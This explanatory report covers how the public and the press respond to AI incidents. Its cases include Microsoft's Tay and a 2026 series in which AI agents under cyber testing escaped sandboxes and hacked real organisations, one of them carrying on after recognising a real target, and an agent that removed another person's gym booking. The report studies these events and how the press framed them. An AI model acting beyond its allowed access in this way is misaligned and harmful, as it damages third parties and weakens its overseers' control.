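# How the public and the media respond to AI incidents, and what drives backlash against developers

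## What counts as an AI incident, and what counts as a public response

An AI incident is an event that becomes publicly known in which an AI system, or somebody's use of one, harms or offends people, or nearly does. Examples include a chatbot insulting its users, a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, and a swindler cloning a voice to empty a bank account. The response depends largely on people who were not there. Journalists may write about the event, readers may come to think worse of AI or of the company behind the system, customers may leave, and legislators may propose new rules. Quite often there is no response. "Backlash" is a useful word for the hostile actions among these responses, such as boycotts, protests, lawsuits, and campaigns for regulation, but it does not cover merely having a low opinion of AI.

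Two definitions of an AI incident are in wide use, and the choice between them affects how many incidents are counted. The first comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legal protections, or to property, communities and the environment. Health includes mental health, and the rights category includes hate speech and damage to a person's reputation. The paper calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm but did not, so near misses count as hazards.

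The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI incidents. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts a near miss as an incident if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not. Editors also consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. They record allegations without ruling on them, so an entry does not prove that the developer did anything wrong.

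Their rules also count a hundred articles about one crash as one incident with a hundred reports, and a later lawsuit or apology over the crash does not count as a second incident. A rise in the number of reports can therefore mean more incidents or just more coverage of each one.

Neither definition requires anybody to be upset, which is a drawback for studying public reaction. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, instead treats an incident as a case of AI going wrong in deployment and sparking a controversy that can force a change in the system. The paper's example is from September 2020, when a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face Twitter's automatic cropping would keep. It kept McConnell's in both. Thousands of systems have biases that nobody notices, but this bias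 became an incident because people saw it, repeated the test and objected. Twitter later stopped cropping images by algorithm.

The working definition above draws on all three. It includes near misses, as the database does, and it counts offence as well as injury. It covers only publicly reported events, because an unreported event cannot change public opinion.

### Failures, misuse and disputed decisions

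In a failure, the system does something that its makers and users did not want. For instance, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing legal errors that an AI tool had generated. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, as when a fraudster makes a fake video of someone's boss, and the tool may work as its developer built it. An incident can be both. If an attacker gets a customer-support chatbot to hand over someone else's account, the attacker has misused the chatbot and the chatbot has also failed. Atherton and McGregor put such security breaches in a separate category, but warn that their categories overlap.

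Part of the public may also be furious about a developer's disputed decisions, such as signing a contract, as OpenAI did with the Pentagon, changing the rules on what its models may do, or withdrawing a product that people had grown fond of. In these cases, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has tricked the system. Most of these events are not incidents by the standard definitions, and Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to leave out stories in which AI figures only as a "corporate affiliation".

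Leaving out disputed company decisions is sensible for a catalogue of harms, but it would remove some of the most useful evidence from a study of backlash. Cancelling a subscription in anger is the same response whether the cause was a chatbot's output or a contract the chief executive signed. Responsibility for a disputed decision is also unusually clear. People can blame the machine for a failure or the user for misuse, but a contract is the company's own decision. If customers punish decisions more harshly than malfunctions, that is evidence of what they object to. A company's response to a failure is also a decision, and it can cause a separate dispute.

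Counting company decisions as incidents makes the category looser. To qualify, a decision must concern what an AI system does, who may use it or for what purpose, and people outside the company must object to it in public. A dispute over an AI company's office lease, for example, would not qualify.

### Attention, salience, attitude and behaviour

"The public turned against the company" can mean at least four things, and often the people who say it have evidence for only one.

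News attention is the amount of coverage an event gets, which researchers can measure by counting articles or broadcast minutes. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Surveys measure it indirectly, for example by asking how much respondents have heard about a subject. An attitude is a lasting evaluation, such as whether someone trusts a company or expects AI to do good or harm. Behaviour is what people do, such as using or deleting a product, suing its maker or protesting outside its office.

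Attention and salience can rise sharply while attitudes stay the same, as an invented example shows. A company called Fennel sells a homework chatbot to schools. One Monday the chatbot tells a twelve-year-old that her teacher is an idiot, and her father posts a screenshot. By Wednesday there are 300 articles about it. A pollster finds that the share of parents who have heard of Fennel has risen from 5% to 40%, but the parents who already had a view of the company haven't changed it, because most of them think the story is funny.

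In the autumn a second story appears, about what Fennel does with pupils' data, and it gets four articles. The few parents who read it stop trusting the company, but their children go on using the chatbot every evening because teachers post the homework there. This time the readers' attitudes have changed, with hardly any coverage and no change in behaviour. In spring a large school district drops Fennel for a cheaper rival. An analyst who knew about the scandal but had only sales figures to measure the response would wrongly conclude that the scandal caused the collapse in revenue.

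Real surveys show a similarly loose connection between awareness, use and opinion of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About half used chatbots, a substantial rise since the summer of 2024, and the share who used ChatGPT had risen from 34% to 44% in a year. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and far fewer expected a positive one.

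The users and the pessimists probably overlap, although these population shares alone can't show that. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% versus 28%), and those under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. Pew changed the wording of its question on chatbot use in 2026, so the exact size of the rise is a little uncertain.

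Staying away from chatbots is an equally poor guide to opinion. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users for their reasons, six in ten named lack of interest as a major one, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Many people who do not use AI are therefore not protesting against anything, so changes in user numbers don't prove that the public is outraged at a company or has forgiven it.

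### A first complete case: Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research division and Bing team launched Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the manner of a teenage girl. In publicity preserved by Snopes (2016), Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The company had some reason for confidence, because Xiaoice, a similar bot it ran in China, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without serious trouble.

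Twitter users soon found that they could get Tay to say what they wanted, because the bot repeated their statements back to them. Older chatbots had done the same to keep a conversation going. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, attributed the trouble partly to this design and partly to an apparent lack of filters for racist labels and other abusive terms. Within hours the account was praising Hitler and abusing women. Not all of this was repetition. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

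Just after midnight on 24 March, after running for about 16 hours, the bot signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. By then or soon after, it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to eWeek. The Wall Street Journal and several other outlets covered the story. Microsoft deleted most of the offensive tweets, but screenshots kept circulating.

Over the next two days Microsoft gave three accounts of what had happened. The first, on Thursday 24 March, described Tay as a learning project, acknowledged that some of its responses were "inappropriate", and said the company was making adjustments. The second focused on users. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, Microsoft said that within the first 24 hours it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft apologised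 on Friday 25 March. Peter Lee, the head of research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that evening. Lee still described a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, and said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

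Five days later, on Wednesday 30 March, Microsoft staff accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The bot got stuck in a loop, sending itself and others the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that the messages took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before the loop stopped and the account went private. Microsoft never relaunched Tay, but it released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

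In its second statement, Microsoft described the incident as misuse. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quoted, made it sound more like a preventable failure, saying the company could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check the tweets by hand for the first few days. Others on Twitter criticized the decision to release the chatbot, and one asked whether anybody at Microsoft had thought about the problem beforehand. All three descriptions fit the facts reasonably well, but choosing among them assigns blame, so a company's own label for an incident deserves some suspicion.

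The public response is harder to establish than the timeline, because the plentiful coverage and Microsoft's fast action are on record but public attitudes are less clear. The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had called a "whore", wrote that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Quinn had direct cause to make this serious criticism, but people who post about a scandal are self-selected, so their posts cannot replace a survey. Users also disagreed with each other. Some were angry because they suspected Microsoft of editing Tay's later replies to make them more acceptable, and they campaigned under the slogan "#JusticeForTay".

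### From incident to backlash

Most people have weak opinions of particular AI companies or none. In *The AI Trust Report* for the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) found that about three quarters of Americans do not know or have no view of Anthropic or xAI. People therefore often have little settled opinion for an incident to shift, and news of a failure may be the first thing they learn about the company.

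From there the steps are roughly the same as they were for Tay, though any of them can fail to happen. The event becomes news, and the coverage presents a problem, a cause and a culprit. Public attitudes worsen and may later recover. People decide whether to blame the machine, its users or its developer, and they may extend that judgement to other systems and companies that were not involved. Some users leave. The developer changes a product or policy, perhaps only temporarily, and defends itself publicly, which may help or make things worse. A harder question is whether many such incidents together explain why opinion of AI has declined for years in the United States and some other countries.

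## How an incident becomes news and how coverage frames it

Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted people on Twitter, where any reporter could read the tweets. Most AI failures happen where reporters can't see them, in a company's test systems or in one person's chat window. Before such a failure can affect public opinion, somebody has to notice it and tell a journalist, and the journalist has to think it's worth a story.

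### Which incidents get reported

Counting articles can't show which events reporters passed over, because those events have no articles. The evidence on how reporters choose what to cover comes from comparing cases, and it supports only rough generalisations.

Several AI incidents in the summer of 2026 allow useful comparisons of coverage. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The story had a famous developer, a named victim and a quotable chief executive on each side, and OpenAI (2026) called the event "unprecedented". A day earlier, OpenAI had described a different pre-release model that escaped its sandbox (an isolated computer for testing) and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No company was hacked in that incident, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach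 caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned it as background to the bigger story.

After a big story, smaller incidents probably become easier to report. Someone in Australia asked an AI agent to book an early-morning gym class, and the agent hacked the gym's system and removed another person's reservation. Reporters covered the incident in August, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They might not have done so without the earlier Hugging Face story.

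Many other incidents may go unreported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic found them by searching 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so the incidents would probably not have become news if Anthropic had not looked for them.

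Journalists also find incidents that no company announces, including some that take investigation to uncover because a screenshot can't show them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and the problems with COMPAS, an American algorithm that predicts reoffending.

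Reporters' choices also determine much of what goes into incident databases. As Allaham and colleagues point out, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both rely on news reports. If coverage of AI harms rises with the number of recorded incidents, that therefore doesn't show that reporters are tracking the real number of incidents. Because the records come from the coverage, the two would rise together even if the real number stayed flat.

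Some accounts of incidents also contain errors. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed hacking by their own models, and a British government institute disclosed only what had happened in its own tests. But the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), a monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, combines these incidents and credits the institute with revealing all of them. Another entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure and more than four months after the first of the events. Anyone who used that date to look for a dip in the polls would check the wrong month.

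### Networked trouble

Users can also turn a malfunction into a public problem without waiting for a company or an official. Shaffer Shane calls this "networked trouble", adapting the feminist writer Sara Ahmed's account of troublemaking. In Ahmed's account, someone disrupts a comfortable situation, for instance by pointing out that a joke is sexist, so that everyone present has to face a harm they had been ignoring. Online, the people involved are not in one room, so the troublemaker needs another way to get their attention.

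Shaffer Shane thinks three features of the Twitter cropping case made this possible. First, users shared the images with their followers, who passed them on, and journalists put screenshots in news stories. Second, the original post supplied a format anybody could copy, with two faces at opposite ends of a long picture. People tried it with other subjects, including characters from *The Simpsons*, and the mixture of jokes and serious accusations helped the issue reach a wider public. Third, each picture recorded what the algorithm had done and still made sense outside Twitter, for example in a newspaper.

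Such a simple picture made the algorithm seem responsible for the racism, rather than the larger arrangement of people and technology behind it. Shaffer Shane suggests that this helped the case for getting rid of the algorithm. A fuller explanation would have been fairer, but probably much harder to share.

Shaffer Shane offers these as hypotheses from one case, in which the critics won. One case can't show how often people find a good format and post their screenshots without success. The hypotheses fit Tay well, since anyone could provoke the bot and screenshot the result, but they fit the 2026 hacking incidents badly because no member of the public could repeat those. Readers had to rely on the accounts of the organisations involved and on reporters' versions of those accounts, so the argument was largely about words.

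### Four frames and their remedies

A frame is the way a report organises an event by picking out a problem, a cause, a culprit and a remedy. Most arguments about AI incidents use one or more of these four:

| Frame | What went wrong | Who or what is to blame | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine out of control | The system did what nobody wanted and nobody could stop | The technology itself | Slow or halt development |
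| Negligent company | The developer skipped ordinary precautions | The developer | Investigations, lawsuits, security rules |
| Human misuse | Somebody used the system to do harm | The user or attacker | Prosecution, limits on access |
| Growing pains | A useful technology still has faults | Nobody in particular | Fix the fault and carry on |

The first press reports on the Hugging Face breach mostly treated the AI as the main actor. Cal Newport collected some of their openings, including The Hill's statement that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" and The Wall Street Journal's description of the breach as "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disagreed with this framing and blamed OpenAI for sidelining basic engineering practices that could have prevented the breach.

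Microsoft used the misuse frame in its second statement about Tay. Anthropic's report is closer to the growing-pains frame because it expresses "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls can overcome this type of risk, although Anthropic also accepted responsibility for the fixes.

These frames lead to different demands. In August, activists protested outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco and called for an international freeze on AI development, which makes sense if nobody can control the machines. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records, which is how officials treat a company they suspect of wrongdoing. Both reactions appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a Washington Post story whose headline combines the negligence and rebellion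 frames.

The security expert Bruce Schneier preferred to compare the models to a genie, which grants a wish but not in the way the wisher expected. He told Inside AI Policy that in the British tests the AI had gone beyond its assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. He also thought that OpenAI had "screwed up really badly" on security. His account usefully separates the model's conduct from the company's. A model can behave alarmingly when its developer has also been careless, so evidence of one doesn't count against the other.

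### What coverage contains, and what it does to readers

Before 2026, out-of-control machines made up a fairly small share of news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms they described. Of the 42,853 articles whose text they could retrieve, 16,312 mentioned at least one negative impact of AI. These came from news outlets in 27 countries.

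Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned a societal risk, with economic risks such as lost jobs appearing in 25.3% and deception or manipulation in 18.5%. Legal and rights-related risks, mostly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Fewer articles mentioned cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI (14.2%), unsafe content such as sexual images of children (8.3%), existential risks, including losing control of AI systems (7.2%), or environmental risks (1.9%). An article could count towards several categories.

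The risks that outlets mentioned varied somewhat with their politics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). The outlets with the least political bias mentioned nearly every kind of risk less often than outlets at either political extreme.

These figures are useful but uncertain. The researchers could not retrieve roughly three quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages. GPT-4o put about 15% of 1,060 hand-sorted harms in a plainly wrong category, so the researchers reported only the six of twelve categories that it classified best. Those six exclude performance failures, safety failures and service disruptions, where many actual incidents would belong. The totals also include predicted harms, so a column about future unemployment counts as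 much as a report of a crash. The categories describe the type of harm and not who or what caused it, so they do not show how often reporters blamed the machine, the company or the user.

Counting articles also cannot show how they affect readers. Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that coverage influences opinion, particularly about new technologies that people have little experience with, but they did not study readers. People may already hold these opinions and choose outlets that share them.

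An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write two accounts of the same hack, one in which the models "went rogue" and one in which the company left a connection open, and give each to a random half of the participants. They would then ask all the participants who was to blame and what the government should do. A difference too large to be chance would have to come from the wording. But the experiment would measure opinion minutes after people had read a single story, whereas in real life they see several competing versions over a few weeks.

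Few studies of attitudes to AI analyse news coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments, and only 3.2% analysed news.

### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Anthropic then made a disclosure, followed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that the OECD's summary had credited with everything. Meta reported a similar incident a day after AISI.

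All of these happened during security tests, in which people ask a model to break into a computer system built for the purpose, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off. The models went on to attack real systems, or tried to. Otherwise the cases differ quite a lot:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | May to July; Hugging Face from about 10 July | From April | 25–28 July |
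| When the organisation noticed | Some staff in late May; security alert on 19 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July; fuller report on 26 August | 30 July | 4 August |
| First coverage | 21 July | 30–31 July | 4 August |
| How models reached the internet | They got round the isolation | Staff left access open by mistake | Testers allowed it |
| Known damage | Access to Hugging Face servers, credentials and some private data | Access to three organisations' systems, including several hundred database rows | No resulting real-world harm found |

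Several outlets attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although it does not appear in the company's first statement. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) did so on 22 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI "said" its models went rogue, and WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* made the phrase sound like an excuse. OpenAI had titled its statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which does not indicate whose models did the hacking.

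Other changes were smaller. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, added "secretly", which was not in the statement. Their headline also described the models as trying to "cheat", which was OpenAI's own word. The plain Axios headline was slightly inaccurate too, because it attributed the incident to "one of its models" when OpenAI had blamed a combination of them.

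Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) contained a more serious mistake about Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic had described its models as having "broken out" in each instance. Anthropic had written that OpenAI's models had "broken out" of a test environment, but that none of its own had deliberately tried to escape. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, the test machines had internet access, although the instructions to Claude said there was none. The article quoted the explanation about the misunderstanding further down, so a careful reader might have spotted the contradiction.

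Eleven days later, another ABC News report, *'A concern to all'* (2026), correctly explained that only OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test. The difference matters for blame because an escape suggests that nobody can contain the model, whereas an open connection suggests that staff did not check.

Anthropic's account was not neutral either. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure to give the models the right values. But it also reported that one older model had carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real organisation, while a newer one had stopped once it realised this. Coverage that left out the older model's behaviour would have been too favourable to Anthropic.

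The press reported AISI's results least accurately. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and warned that these were "not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* described 19 instances in which "an agent went rogue". It also said that an agent had adopted a new identity to continue, when AISI had written that the agent considered doing so, and it left out that AISI had found no resulting harm. It did report that the testers had disabled some safeguards and that the models had not forced their way onto the internet. ABC News, in the article that corrected the record on Anthropic, wrote that the agent had "tricked" humans, but according to AISI, the human reviewer had refused the malicious code.

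Axios published a plainer version on the day of AISI's report, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Framing could also vary within one outlet. Scientific American pointed out that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice and quoted an expert who denied that the models had run amok, but its article on AISI's findings is headlined *AI agents went rogue again*.

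By September, coverage barely mentioned the people involved. The headline of PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) is hard to reconcile with reports in which people chose the task, switched off safeguards and, in AISI's case, deliberately provided the internet connection. These examples are not a random sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common such errors were. But most of them overstate the machine's intention and independence and leave out the people who set up the test.

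### Press exaggeration and late disclosure

Some critics thought the exaggeration helped the companies. Fortune (2026) argued that if the public believes AI agents act on their own, people overlook human responsibility for building them. Khlaaf made a similar point and added that talk of autonomy makes the product look extremely powerful. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*.

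Lawfare said the breach had become a "product demo." That doesn't mean OpenAI wanted the hack to happen, and Lawfare explicitly declined to accuse the company of staging it. Schneier thought OpenAI had tried to turn the event into a publicity success and failed. He seems right about the failure, since attorneys general were writing letters and members of Congress were asking for testimony.

"Rogue" was arguably not much of an exaggeration. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC that the hack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Another expert had said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom agreed that they were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test, but found it deeply misleading to conclude that they had not gone rogue. People who worry about uncontrollable AI have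 long imagined a system that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted, and this incident was a small example.

OpenAI itself eventually used fairly strong language. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". It described some agents as having "walked away" from the group on ethical grounds, and published excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning in which they called themselves a "swarm".

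The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticised one writer who had described the AI agents' frustration, sacrifices and deaths, and compared one of them to Alexander the Great. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI had supplied most of the material for portraying the agents as a group of schemers.

The companies' timing is harder to defend, although much of what looks like late disclosure was late detection. Anthropic's incidents began in April, but the company didn't identify them until 24 July. It told its contractor and the victims it could reach on 27 July, and published on 30 July. AISI took a week from discovery to publication, and OpenAI learned of its own model's part in those tests only on 3 August, the day before AISI published. Taking about a week to publish is not scandalous for an organisation investigating a break-in, but the late detection does mean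 that nobody was watching the tests closely enough while they ran.

OpenAI's first account was less complete. In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gave the impression that the company had caught the problem itself. But the timeline in the August report puts the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. In late May, eight weeks before OpenAI told anyone outside the company, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The public first heard many of these details on 5 August, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at a security conference in Las Vegas.

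OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, and the leaders who handled an earlier security problem on 5 July apparently did not know about the agents' messages, so the omission may have been due to ignorance rather than concealment. Either way, it affected the coverage. In July reporters had a dramatic account of what the models did but very little about what the staff had missed, so the easiest story to write was about a machine out of control. Once OpenAI published the dates, coverage shifted to the company, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

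## How fast attitudes fall after an incident, and how far they recover

To find out whether an incident changed people's minds, pollsters have to ask similar people the same question before it and soon after it, because some effects may fade within weeks. Pollsters rarely do this. The best evidence is about driverless cars, and most of it concerns one crash in Arizona in March 2018. There is less evidence about chatbots, and it is less direct.

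### Telling a real change from sampling error

If a pollster asks a thousand people a question and then asks a different thousand, the two results will differ slightly even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a share p₁ of n₁ people are afraid of something in the first poll, and a share p₂ of n₂ people in the second. The standard error of the change, which is roughly how big a difference chance alone tends to produce, is

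√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Chance produces a change of more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty, so pollsters usually treat anything larger as real.

AAA, the American federation of motoring clubs, has been polling people about self-driving cars since 2016. In January 2017 it interviewed 1,012 adults by telephone and found that 78% of drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA, 2017). By December the figure had dropped to 63% (Fortune, 2018).

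On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests there and in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). National newspapers, technology sites and social media covered the crash. Stanford CIS (2018) pointed out that about 100 other people died on American roads the same day, and their deaths would not make international news.

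AAA polled again on 5–8 April, about three weeks after the crash. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* reported that the share of drivers who were afraid had risen from 63% to 73%. With sample sizes of 1,004 and 1,014, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points, and the 10-point rise is nearly five times that.

| AAA poll | Adults interviewed | Afraid to ride | Change since the previous poll | 95% margin on the change |
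|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 1,012 | 78% | | |
| December 2017 | 1,004 | 63% | −15 | ±3.9 |
| April 2018 | 1,014 | 73% | +10 | ±4.0 |
| January 2019 | 1,008 | 71% | −2 | ±3.9 |

These margins are a little too small. The sample sizes count all adults, but AAA gave the 2017 and 2018 percentages for drivers only, so the true base is smaller. AAA also gave its April poll a margin of error of 4 points, but the simple formula gives 3.1 for a sample that size. If 85% of the adults drove, and the extra error was similar in both polls, the margin on the change would be nearly 6 points. The rise is still too big to be sampling error.

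It is less clear whether the crash caused the rise. The share of frightened drivers had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and no famous event explains that fall. The rise after Tempe was smaller, so the share was still lower in the third poll than in the first. Opinion of driverless cars, or at least AAA's measurement of it, evidently moves a lot for other reasons.

The December reading may have been unusually low. After an odd poll result, the next one tends to be more ordinary, whatever happens in between. According to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), the crashes affected Millennials most, because the share of them who were afraid rose from 49% in December to 64%. But that share had been 73% in January 2017, so it had fallen 24 points before it rose. Millennials' opinions may be volatile, or AAA may have reached an unusually relaxed group of them that December.

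Some comparisons from the same period are much weaker evidence. In December 2017, 46% of drivers told AAA they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe sharing the road with one while walking or cycling. The second situation is more alarming to imagine, so the 17-point difference doesn't reliably measure a change in attitudes.

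The think tank Brookings reported a "drop in favorability" because 20% of its respondents viewed self-driving cars favourably, compared with 32% in a Morning Consult poll taken just after the crash. But the polls were run by different pollsters, and the unfavourable shares were almost the same (59% and 57%). Most of the difference was therefore due to more Brookings respondents having no opinion, and the share with no opinion depends heavily on how a pollster words the choices.

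An earlier crash had produced a much smaller change. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and the news came out on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners polled more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July, having also surveyed Americans about six weeks earlier. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that interest in self-driving cars fell by about 3 points between the two surveys, while awareness of them rose by about 10. If both samples had about 1,500 people, the margin of error on a change near 50% is 3.6 points, so the fall in interest could be chance, but the rise in awareness is too large to be.

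### A survey already under way in March 2018

Attitudes can change between polls taken months apart because of events other than the incident. A survey already under way when an incident occurs avoids most of this problem, because researchers can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after.

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of what pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in the United States thought of automated vehicles. The survey ran from about two weeks before the Tempe crash until 30 April, six weeks after it, and collected answers from 1,409 adults. Nobody knew the crash was coming, so it should not have affected who answered before it and who answered after. This makes the survey a natural experiment, with the early respondents as the comparison group.

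Tapiro and colleagues measured general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety, and all four dropped significantly after the crash. General impression, trust and acceptance were back at their earlier levels about a month later, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed. The study also accounted for respondents' age, gender, education, place of residence and main means of transport, which helps if early and late respondents differed. Younger, more educated and male respondents had more positive attitudes on average.

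Perceived safety may have taken longest to recover because a fatal crash is direct evidence about safety, while a person's general impression of driverless cars also depends on things the crash did not affect, such as whether they would like to read on the way to work. The survey did not test this explanation.

Social scientists often use this design, and *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, examines its assumptions. The people interviewed before and after the event must be comparable, and nothing else relevant must happen at the same time. Neither condition fully holds here. A Tesla Model X was involved in another widely reported fatal crash later in March, so the "after" period reflects at least two accidents.

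It is harder to judge whether the respondents before and after the crash are comparable, because Tapiro and colleagues did not survey the same people twice. If technology enthusiasts tend to respond early, average attitudes will decline as the survey goes on, even without a crash. That can't explain the recovery, because a steady decline would not reverse after a month.

A more worrying possibility is that the crash changed who wanted to answer the survey. People who had just read about Herzberg's death and were angry about it may have been more likely to open a questionnaire on automated vehicles. If they lost interest after a few weeks and the usual respondents returned, attitudes would appear to fall and recover even if no individual had changed their mind. Adjusting for age and education would not remove this effect.

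The sample was also small for tracking weekly changes. If answers had arrived evenly, about 350 people would have answered before the crash and about 175 in each week after it. For a yes-or-no question near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between those groups is about 9 points. Attitudes that had "returned" to their earlier level may therefore still have been several points lower without the survey detecting it.

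This kind of study also produces false positives too often. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, a preprint, reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, on survey data from 40 countries. A sound method would find a "significant" effect in 5% of these tests, but the standard methods found one more than twice as often. A single result that barely passes the usual threshold therefore deserves less confidence than it normally gets. Here, the simultaneous AAA rise makes the initial drop fairly credible, but nothing comparable supports the one-month recovery.

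AAA's next poll seems to contradict that finding. In January 2019, ten months after the crash, 71% of respondents were still afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concluded that attitudes "have not rebounded". The two findings may be compatible, because fear of riding in a car is closer to perceived safety, which Tapiro and colleagues did not see recover, than to trust or general impression. But if the December 2017 figure of 63% was a fluke, it was not a normal level for attitudes to return to.

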